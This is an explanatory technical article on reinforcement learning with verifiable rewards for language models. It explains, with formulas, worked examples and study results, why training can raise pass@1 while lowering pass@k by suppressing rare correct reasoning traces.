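# How reinforcement learning suppresses rare correct reasoning, and why pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions

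## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and two ways of scoring it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program marks each attempt right or wrong. The model is then updated to make attempts like the right ones more probable and attempts like the wrong ones less probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for refining language models after their initial training, introduced the name and replaced the model usually trained to score answers with a verification function.

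Researchers score the trained model in two ways. Pass@1 is the expected accuracy of a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The two scores often rise together, but standard RLVR can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k, and training that optimizes pass@k directly can do the reverse. Both effects follow from how the update works and from simple arithmetic about averages.

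### Sampling, checking and updating

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. Sixteen attempts at the same problem therefore usually give sixteen different responses. A trace is one complete response, including its reasoning and final answer. Some traces are common, and others might turn up once in a thousand attempts. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study.

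*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a well-known run of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 traces for each. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one; for code, a compiler ran the program against test cases. Correct formatting earned a second reward of equal weight. Because nothing graded the reasoning, a trace could earn full marks for accuracy by reaching the right number through bad reasoning, or none if a sound argument had a slip in the last line. Over 10,400 steps, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

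Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model produces trace y on problem x, and r(x, y) for the reward, 1 or 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise the expected reward J(θ), which with 0/1 rewards is simply pass@1 on the training problems. Nobody can sum over every possible trace, so the method relies on an identity, ∇π = π ∇log π, that turns the gradient into an average over the model's own samples:

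∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

This is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model being trained. The factor ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes trace y more probable, and the reward scales the step in that direction.

In this basic form, a wrong trace contributes nothing to the update. In practice, training programs subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the average reward on that problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting any baseline that depends only on the problem leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all traces always sum to one. The subtraction reduces noise, but it also gives a wrong trace a negative score, so the update lowers that trace's probability. Reward minus baseline is called the advantage, and the part of an update that comes from traces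 with negative advantage is called the negative gradient.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same problem. The training program draws N traces, collects their rewards, and computes for each one

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_N)) / std(r_1, …, r_N)

where std is the standard deviation within the group. Every token of trace i receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and a learned reward model, and the DeepSeek-R1 run kept the formula but put rule-based checks in the model's place.

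With 0/1 rewards and m correct traces out of N, the formula reduces to √((N − m)/m) for each correct trace and −√(m/(N − m)) for each wrong one. If N = 16 and four traces are correct, each correct trace gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and the fifteen wrong ones get −0.26 each. If fifteen are correct, they get +0.26 each and the one wrong trace gets −3.87. Traces with the rarer outcome in their group are therefore weighted more heavily. Part of this effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out. Under Dr. GRPO, a single correct trace out of 16 gets only +0.94. The textbook describes this as a possible drawback, since a hard problem with one success may be worth learning from.

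GRPO also limits the size of each step. Once the probability of a token with positive advantage has grown by a set proportion, often 20%, the update stops increasing it. *DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 effectively has no ceiling.

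If all sixteen traces are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all sixteen are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean of 0. In both cases the problem contributes nothing to the update, apart from any separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The chance that a group of N traces is all correct or all wrong is p^N + (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one trace solves the problem. With N = 16, this almost never happens at p = 0.60, but it happens 44% of the time at p = 0.05 and 85% of the time at p = 0.01.

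Drawing more traces helps but takes more compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that it takes about 10 draws on average to see both a success and a failure when p = 0.1, and the same calculation gives about 100 when p = 0.01. *DAPO* discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. In its runs, the share of all-correct groups kept rising during training, so without this filter fewer and fewer problems would have contributed to each update. But the filter cannot reinforce a correct trace that is never drawn. A trace with probability 0.001 appears in a group of sixteen about 1.6% of the time. In the other groups, its probability changes only as a side effect of changes to the probabilities of other traces.

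### What pass@1 and pass@k measure

Let p(x) be the success probability of problem x: the chance that one sampled trace passes the checker. Pass@1 is the average of p(x) over the problems in a benchmark. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p(x), so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p(x))^k, and pass@k is the average of

1 − (1 − p(x))^k

The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes pass@1 as reliability, meaning what a user gets from a single answer, and pass@k as capability or coverage. Coverage here means the share of problems that a model solves at least once within a large, stated number of attempts. The practical value of pass@k depends on being able to recognise the correct attempt among the k, which a programmer with good tests can do but someone asking for a medical opinion generally cannot.

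The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be wide. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested OpenAI's early code model Codex on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

They also supplied the estimator that the field still uses. The obvious procedure is to draw exactly k traces and see whether any is correct, but the result is very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

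1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k traces that contain no correct one. Say n = 5, c = 2 and k = 2. Five traces make ten pairs, the three wrong traces make three pairs, and the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate, 2/5, and put it into the formula for pass@k, which gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. That estimate is biased, and the bias runs low: the shortcut amounts to drawing with replacement, so it counts "pairs" in which the same wrong trace appears twice.

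A single pool of n samples is enough to estimate pass@k for every k up to n. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), for example, draws 256 traces per problem and reports pass@1 through pass@256. The estimate becomes crude at the top of that range. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that when k = n, the formula gives 1 if the pool contains any correct trace and 0 otherwise. A problem with p(x) = 0.001 would have no correct trace in about 77% of 256-trace pools, so finding none is weak evidence that the model can never solve the problem.

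### Why large k depends on the hardest problems

Chen and colleagues show three of their problems, and Codex's chances of solving them in one attempt are 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, respectively. The pass@k formula gives the other values in each row.

| p(x) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.993 |

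At k = 100, the model is almost certain to solve the first two problems, so only a very large drop in its success probability on them would noticeably lower the score. Doubling its success probability on the third, from 0.005 to 0.010, would raise that problem's pass@100 from 0.394 to 0.634, but its pass@1 by only half a percentage point.

As a rule of thumb, the problems that matter at a given k are those with p(x) near 1/k. A problem with p(x) = 1/k has roughly a 63% chance of being solved within k attempts. That chance is nearly 100% if p(x) is ten times higher, and about 10% if it is ten times lower. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for their model of training, in which coverage depends on the benchmark's tail of low-success problems rather than on average pass@1.

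*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of that tail in repeated-sampling data on 128 mathematics problems. For each problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. But the average success rate across the benchmark approaches 100% far more slowly, with the gap shrinking as a power of k, because a small fraction of the problems have tiny success probabilities.

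### Both directions in one example

A made-up benchmark of two problems, one easy and one hard, is enough to produce both effects.

| Model | p, easy problem | p, hard problem | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.668 |
| Sharpened model | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.480 | 0.539 |
| Broadened model | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.300 | 0.860 |

The sharpened model gains 35 percentage points on the easy problem and loses four on the hard one, so its pass@1 is much higher. With eight attempts, the gain on the easy problem hardly matters, because the starting model already solved it 99.9% of the time, but the chance of solving the hard problem drops from 34% to 8%. Overall, the sharpened model is still ahead at two attempts and behind from three onwards.

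In the broadened model, the chance of solving the easy problem in one attempt drops to 0.45, which lowers pass@1 by more than the gain on the hard problem raises it. With eight attempts, the model still solves the easy problem 99% of the time, and its chance of solving the hard problem rises from 34% to 73%.

Standard RLVR, which maximises expected single-attempt reward, tends to produce the sharpened pattern. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found it across several model families and benchmarks. The concentration of probability on already favoured traces is usually called sharpening, and a pass@k inversion is when pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k falls below the base model's. This inversion is common, but Cheng and colleagues report a planning task on which standard RLVR raised both scores. The broadened pattern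 occurs mainly when training optimises pass@k itself. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute the accompanying fall in pass@1 to the extra weight that such training puts on seldom-solved problems.

A similar trade-off exists without any training. Sampling temperature controls how varied a model's samples are. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Comparing two models at a single temperature may therefore favour one at small k and the other at large k.

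### Why it takes at least two problems

If a model's chance p of solving a given problem in one attempt rises, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also rises for every k. So if average pass@1 and average pass@k over a benchmark move in opposite directions, p must have risen on at least one problem and fallen on at least one other.

This means that training can narrow the variety of a model's solutions without lowering pass@k, so lost variety alone does not explain inversion. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem by coordinates in 60% of traces and by a reflection in 5%, and training changes these shares to 95% and zero. The model has lost a rare correct way of reasoning, but p(x) has risen from 0.65 to 0.95, so pass@k on that problem is higher at every k. The loss lowers coverage only if some other problem can be solved by the reflection and not by coordinates,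 and if the update made on the first problem also suppresses the reflection on the second.

An update made for one problem can change success on another, because all problems share one set of parameters. This effect is called interference. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that inversion requires interference in the idealised case where training follows the exact gradient. In that case, if each problem had its own policy, no p(x) would ever fall. When training uses small groups of sampled traces, success on a problem can dip temporarily by chance, even without interference. Barakat and colleagues similarly note that the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point the same way on any one problem, and can conflict only when training averages over problems.

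## Evidence that standard training raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k

Early evidence of the gap came from *DeepSeekMath*, the February 2024 paper that introduced GRPO. It compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Training improved the accuracy of a majority vote over K attempts, which succeeds when the correct answer is the most common one, but not pass@K. The DeepSeek team inferred that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its underlying ability.

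Flat pass@K is weaker evidence than a drop would be. The setup also differed from current RLVR practice. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, a learned reward model scored the traces, and the training questions came from the instruction-tuning data. The team suspected that the combination of familiar questions and plain sampling partly explained why pass@K stayed flat.

### The curves in mathematics, code and vision

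Yue and colleagues posted the systematic comparison in April 2025 and revised it that November. For mathematics, they used models that other groups had released. Most came from SimpleRL-Zoo, whose developers started from Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained these models with GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correctness. Yue and colleagues also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B because both did well on AIME 2024. The six benchmarks ranged in difficulty from GSM8K to AIME.

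Both models in a pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The temperature was 0.6 and top-p was 0.95, so at each step the sampler discarded the least likely tokens, which together held roughly 5% of the probability. A model could therefore never produce a trace that included a discarded token, however many attempts it got. Yue and colleagues drew 128 traces per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the small, hard ones.

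In every comparison, the trained model led at k = 1, but the base model's curve rose more steeply and overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO were nearly 30 points above their base models at k = 1 but below them at the largest k. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and small gaps mean little. For the 7B SimpleRL-Zoo pair, though, Yue and colleagues list which problems each model solved. The base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

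The code experiments address the worry that a large k gives lucky guesses more chances in mathematics, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues tested Code-R1, a 7B model trained on 12,000 programming tasks, on three benchmarks, and the larger DeepCoder-14B on one of them, LiveCodeBench. They found the same pattern as in mathematics. On a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the model before training solved 23 and Code-R1 solved 20. Code-R1 solved one problem that the earlier model had missed, but missed four that the earlier model had solved.

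The vision experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on geometry problems with diagrams and tested on MathVista and MathVision with the multiple-choice questions removed. Again, the starting model had wider coverage than the trained one at large k. The starting models in code and vision had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation (training on a stronger model's responses), so the crossing also occurs when training doesn't start from a raw pretrained model.

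### More problems near 1, more at exactly 0

Yue and colleagues also plotted the number of problems at each level of accuracy, which shows how the average fell. For Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva, training increased the number of problems with accuracy near 1 or exactly 0, and reduced the number around 0.1 or 0.2. This matches the sharpened pattern in the two-problem example.

A zero means only that no sampled trace was correct, so some of these problems may still be solvable. But both models had the same number of attempts, so more zeros after training suggest lower success probabilities on hard problems.

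To see when pass@k starts to fall, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level math, and held out another 821 for testing. All values are percentages.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
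| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 kept falling. On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by almost 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, pass@256 rose from 96.2 to 97.2 before falling to 95.4. So the drop in pass@256 as pass@1 rises depends partly on how long training runs, and a researcher who stops early may not see it.

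### What the controls rule out

To check whether GRPO itself is at fault, for instance because it divides by the standard deviation, Yue and colleagues compared it with five other algorithms (PPO, ReMax, RLOO, Reinforce++ and DAPO), which differ mainly in how they compute the baseline and limit each step. On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 ranged only from 23.8 to 28.1 and pass@256 from 67.0 to 69.7, so the results don't suggest that GRPO is unusually harmful. The comparison is much weaker evidence that every algorithm loses coverage, because it uses GRPO's results from step 150, before most of the loss occurred. At pass@256, three of the six algorithms were slightly above the base model on the test problems, and all six were on MATH500.

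Eight traces per problem may also be too few to catch rare successes. Using 32 traces improved pass@k a little, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Yue and colleagues could run only 220 steps with 32 traces, and pass@1 had not yet levelled off. Since coverage declines as training continues, some of the improvement may reflect less training.

Yang (2026) makes a cleaner comparison in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 100 updates, using groups of 4, 8 or 16, and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems, with 4,096 attempts at each of the 700 hardest. The trained models fell behind the base model at k = 214, 178 and 234, respectively. Group size made no consistent difference within that range, but groups of several hundred might.

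A mild KL penalty evidently does not prevent the loss of coverage. The penalty discourages the model from moving away from the base model, so it should help if coverage falls because nothing holds the model near its starting point. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower. That was a single run at a single strength, so it is not enough to conclude that the penalty does harm. Yang's main runs all included a penalty of the same strength, and their pass@k curves still crossed those of the base model. A further run with a penalty one-tenth as strong crossed at k = 216, almost exactly where its counterpart did. A strong enough penalty would have to prevent the loss, if only by preventing the model from changing at all.

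The last control tests whether lower entropy explains the loss at large k. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It usually drops during training, which makes attempts less varied, so extra attempts help less. Raising the temperature increases entropy again. On AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, the trained model's entropy was 0.22 at a temperature of 0.6, and raising the temperature to 0.9 brought it to the base model's level of about 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly, but the trained model still trailed the base model at large k, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Raising the temperature is an imprecise remedy because it makes every unlikely token more likely, including those that lead to errors, and cannot restore the particular choices that a hard problem needs.

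Yang also included a control that Yue and colleagues lacked, a copy of the same base model trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions. The solutions covered 1,405 of the training problems. This copy gained 12 points in pass@1, compared with 23 for GRPO with groups of 8, but its pass@k was higher than the base model's at every k up to 4,096. At k = 4,096, it solved 24 more of the 3,000 problems than the base model, while the GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer. Further training on mathematics therefore does not have to reduce coverage, although the two methods also train on different material, since only supervised fine-tuning provides worked solutions.

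### Replications and a stricter test

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced this pattern in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the roughly 7,500 training problems of MATH. On MATH-500, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5 to 77.5 and lowered pass@256 from 96.2 to 93.0, with the trained and base models' scores crossing between k = 4 and k = 8. On AIME 2025 the scores met at about k = 16, and at k = 256 the trained model solved 14 of the 30 problems while the base model solved 16. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, caused larger losses at k = 256, of 9.8 points on OlympiadBench and 8.5 on Minerva, similar in size to what Yue and colleagues had seen on Minerva.

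The tradeoff also worsened with longer training. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, pass@1 averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3 to 37.7, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model never solved in 256 attempts, but it lost a larger number that the base model had solved.

A crossing on a plot may be due to chance, since the loss at large k comes from only a few per cent of the problems. The estimates for every k also come from the same pool of traces, so errors at neighbouring points on a curve are correlated. Separate error bars at each k do not account for this. Yang takes the difference between the two models on the same problems and computes a band that should contain the entire true difference curve with 95% confidence. A crossing counts only if the band lies wholly above zero at some k and wholly below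 zero at a larger k.

Yang applied this test to the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, with 1,000 problems and 128 traces per problem. All four models' curves visibly crossed those of their base models, at k between 25 and 74. The 32B model led its base model by 14.8 points at k = 1 but trailed it by 2.1 points at k = 128. But only the 7B model narrowly passed the test, and it no longer passed once Yang corrected for the number of models tested.

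This weakens the original evidence less than it may seem to. Half of Yang's problems came from MATH-500 and half from another model's training data, so the test doesn't address the 9-point gap on Minerva. It also has little power to detect small losses. For a 1.5B model called ProRL, Yang estimates that 1,000 problems with 256 traces each would reveal the loss only about 21% of the time, and that a reliable test would need about 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps far more than adding traces, so a benchmark of 30 problems can hardly settle the question, however many traces researchers sample for each one.

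Yang also found that the cap on response length can affect whether the curves cross, which makes published curves harder to interpret. Evaluations mark unfinished responses wrong, and base models often reach the cap more than trained ones do. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B failed to finish 12.2% of its responses, its base model failed to finish 30.6%, and the curves did not cross. With 16,000 tokens, the curves crossed visibly but failed the test. With 32,000 tokens, they passed it on the same 1,000 problems. The short cap had hidden a real crossing by lowering the base model's scores. A short cap can also put trained models at a disadvantage. On programming problems with a cap of 2,000 tokens, the trained models reached the cap more often than their base model and scored below it at every k.

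For a fairer comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set and sampled 128 responses per problem, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens each. The changes are in percentage points relative to the base model.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Curves cross at | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | k = 22 | yes |
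| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | k = 25 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no crossing | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | k = 15 | no |

The two small models show a real inversion of about two points. The two larger ones show no loss that the test can detect, and AceReason stayed ahead throughout. This difference could come from size, training data or method, and four models are too few to tell which. Yue and colleagues found crossings at 14B and 32B, which counts against size as the explanation.

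Newer base models may also need a larger k to catch up with their RL-trained versions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the trained model was still ahead at k = 16, by 40.0% to 30.0%. At k = 256, however, it solved 61.4% of the problems, while a hybrid they built from the two models solved 67.5% and kept nine tenths of the gain in pass@1. The hybrid samples from the base model and takes the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differ, about 4% of the time. Because it has to run both models at every step, it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

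The experiments give good evidence that long enough training reduces coverage, at least in many models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but they do not identify the cause. They compare the number of problems solved before and after hundreds of updates, and different processes could produce the same counts. Zhang and colleagues found a weak version of the pattern without any training. They sampled from Qwen3-4B-Base in a way that approximates raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power, which favours responses that were already likely. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 71.1 to 73.5, while the number of problems solved within eight attempts fell from 408 to 400. A difference of eight problems out of 500 is small and may be noise. But no parameters changed, so the drop cannot have come from an update for one problem harming performance on another. A rise in pass@1 and a fall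 in pass@k therefore do not by themselves show whether such harm occurred in a trained model.

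## How a common correct solution crowds out a rare one to the same problem

The simplest way for training to suppress a rare correct trace involves only one problem. Suppose a model usually solves the problem one way and occasionally another. The checker gives both solutions a reward of 1, so the expected reward depends only on the total probability of correct traces, not on how it is divided among them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that a model earns the maximum reward whether it puts all its probability on one correct trace or spreads it evenly over every correct trace. The reward alone therefore cannot determine what happens to the rare solution, which depends on how the update works and which traces happen to be in each group.

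### One exact update

Take a model that chooses among a few complete answers to one problem. Each answer can stand for a whole family of traces that use the same method. The model gives answer i a score z_i, its logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Let r_i be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that total success on the problem is J = Σ_i r_i p_i. Raising z_i increases p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. Adding up the effects on J gives

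∂J/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − J)

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to prove that repeated exact updates bring the expected reward to its maximum. The factor r_i − J is the advantage, which is the same for every correct answer. The factor p_i is larger for a common correct answer than for a rare one, so the common answer gets a larger update.

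Probabilities must sum to one, so an answer can lose probability even when its logit rises. For a small step,

change in log p_i = Δz_i − Σ_j p_j Δz_j

An answer's probability increases only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change across all answers. The table applies this to two starting points, with changes per unit of step size.

| Answer | Starting probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
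|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 0.90 | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Rare correct | 0.05 | +0.0025 | −0.036 |
| Wrong | 0.05 | −0.0475 | −0.086 |
| | | | |
| Common correct | 0.50 | +0.240 | +0.240 |
| Rare correct | 0.02 | +0.0096 | +0.0092 |
| Wrong | 0.48 | −0.2496 | −0.250 |

When the common answer starts with a probability of 0.90, the rare correct answer loses probability even though its advantage is positive and the update uses the exact gradient. The rare answer's logit rises by 0.0025, but the probability-weighted average logit rises by 0.038, almost entirely because of the common answer. When the common answer starts at 0.50, the rare answer gains probability, but 26 times more slowly than the common one.

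Even that small gain depends on there being only one wrong answer. If there are 48 wrong answers with a probability of 0.01 each, the rare correct answer changes by −0.108 instead of +0.0092, which is almost as large a fall as the −0.123 for each wrong answer. Each wrong answer is now so rare that it gets only a small push downwards, which frees less probability for the others. Language models tend to make many different mistakes on a hard problem, so this case is probably more realistic.

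The gain also doesn't last. With small steps, the difference in exp(−z) between two correct answers stays constant, which makes it possible to calculate the whole path. If the common correct answer starts at 0.50, the rare one at 0.02 and wrong answers at 0.48, the rare answer never gets noticeably above 0.02. It falls to 0.016 by the time total success reaches 0.81, and to 0.004 by 0.99. The common answer is then 241 times as likely as the rare one, up from 25 times at the start.

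Lochab and colleagues prove in general that the expected log-ratio of two correct answers grows at each step in proportion to the gap between their probabilities, so an existing gap tends to widen. They also ran GRPO on a small softmax model with three correct answers, where they could measure every probability exactly. Nearly all the probability ended up on the answer that was most likely at the start.

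### The same reward with a different update

The result depends on describing the model by its logits and measuring the size of a step by how much it changes them. The natural policy gradient instead measures a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities. A lemma in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that for a softmax model, this update multiplies each probability by exp(ηA_i), where η sets the step size and A_i is the advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

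Every correct answer has the same advantage, so their probabilities all grow by the same factor. Suppose the common correct answer starts at 0.90, the rare correct answer at 0.05 and the wrong answer at 0.05. Both correct answers initially gain about 5% per unit of step size. The common one stays 18 times as likely as the rare one, and they finish at about 0.947 and 0.053, so the rare answer now gains probability under the same reward as before.

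In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) analyse GRPO in this second geometry and find that, on average, training does not change the ratios among correct traces. They still expect variety to disappear, because real updates use small random samples. Nothing corrects the ratios after a chance deviation, so they drift until only one or a few correct traces remain. The same equation describes how a gene variant can take over a small population by chance. Lochab and colleagues found a similar effect when they started their small model with equal probabilities on all three correct answers. GRPO still collapsed onto one of them, and which one was arbitrary.

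The conclusion is similar when training penalizes moving away from the base model. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies the model that best balances reward against this penalty, and names two biases. "Reinforcement bias" means that a correct trace gains probability in proportion to its probability in the base model, which leaves the mix of correct traces unchanged. "Selection bias" does change the mix, because a correct trace earns reward only if it is sampled, and likelier traces are sampled more often.

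Neither geometry describes a real language model, in which traces share billions of parameters, the optimiser rescales the gradient, and clipping limits each step. The derivations show that a correct trace can lose probability to another correct trace even when the reward contains no errors, but not how much this happens in practice. In both geometries, a rare trace ends up with less probability when the sample misses it than when the sample includes it.

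### Correct traces that a group misses

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group misses a rare trace and still changes the model. Let m be total success on a problem and t the combined probability of some set of rare correct traces. The chance that a group of N traces is mixed, and so produces an update, but contains nothing from the rare set is

(1 − t)^N − (m − t)^N − (1 − m)^N

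The first term is the probability that no draw is from the rare set. The other two terms subtract the probability that every draw in the group is a correct trace outside the rare set and the probability that every draw is wrong. The table uses m = 0.5 and t = 0.02.

| Group size N | Chance of an update | Chance of an update that misses the rare set | Share of updates that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
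| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 96% |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 85% |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 52% |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

The chance of a harmful update is therefore highest at intermediate group sizes, which most researchers have the compute to run. But the last column falls steadily. Groups of two are no better at finding rare traces, and they do less damage per step only because half of them produce no update.

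Plyusov and colleagues analyse a single update in a softmax model and show that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the probability of the correct answers missing from the sampled group falls. The update raises the probability of sampled correct answers, which lowers the probability of unsampled answers because all the probabilities must sum to one. It also lowers the probability of sampled wrong answers, which pushes the probability of unsampled answers back up. On a problem that the model already solves often, the first effect tends to be larger, so the missed correct answers become less likely.

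The formula also directly pushes down every unsampled answer, because it assigns those answers zero reward and then subtracts a positive baseline. In GRPO, however, advantages sum to zero within a group, so in a simple softmax model the logit of an unsampled answer would not change, and its probability could fall only through normalisation.

They then simulated a model with 128,000 possible answers, of which 10,000 were correct. The correct answers together started with about 63% of the probability. One of them started at about 0.0005, and each of the others at about 0.00006. They tracked how much of the correct answers' original probability survived over 1,000 steps, counting any correct answer's loss even if another correct answer gained.

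Total success rose at every group size. It rose slowly with small groups, and most correct answers kept their probability. It rose quickly with intermediate groups, but most correct answers lost nearly all their probability to a few others. Only the largest groups, of 131,072 samples, preserved almost all the correct answers. By the formula, an update at that size has less than a 0.1% chance of missing a typical correct answer.

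Plyusov and colleagues say that the group sizes at which this happens depend on the made-up starting probabilities. The simulated objective may also exaggerate the effect. It multiplies each sampled advantage by the answer's probability, while GRPO uses the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Common answers therefore get extra weight in the simulation, in addition to being sampled more often.

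### Group size in a real model

Plyusov and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 39,000 mathematics problems, using five group sizes. The scores are percentages, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Group size N | pass@1 | pass@256 | Loss on rare correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
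| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

The last column comes from a separate measurement of rare correct traces, and gives the rise in their average negative log-probability per token after training. To collect these traces, the team sampled 800 from the base model for each of 256 training problems, kept the correct ones, and selected the 1% with the lowest probability per token under the base model, 1,263 in all. A rise of 0.68 means that a typical token in these traces became about half as likely. Since a trace contains hundreds of tokens or more, the whole trace became many orders of magnitude less likely.

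This is fairly direct evidence that rare correct traces lose probability, and the loss is largest where pass@256 is lowest. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the least likely 1% of traces may be unusual in wording or layout as well as in reasoning. Any training that makes the model's style more uniform would also make them less likely.

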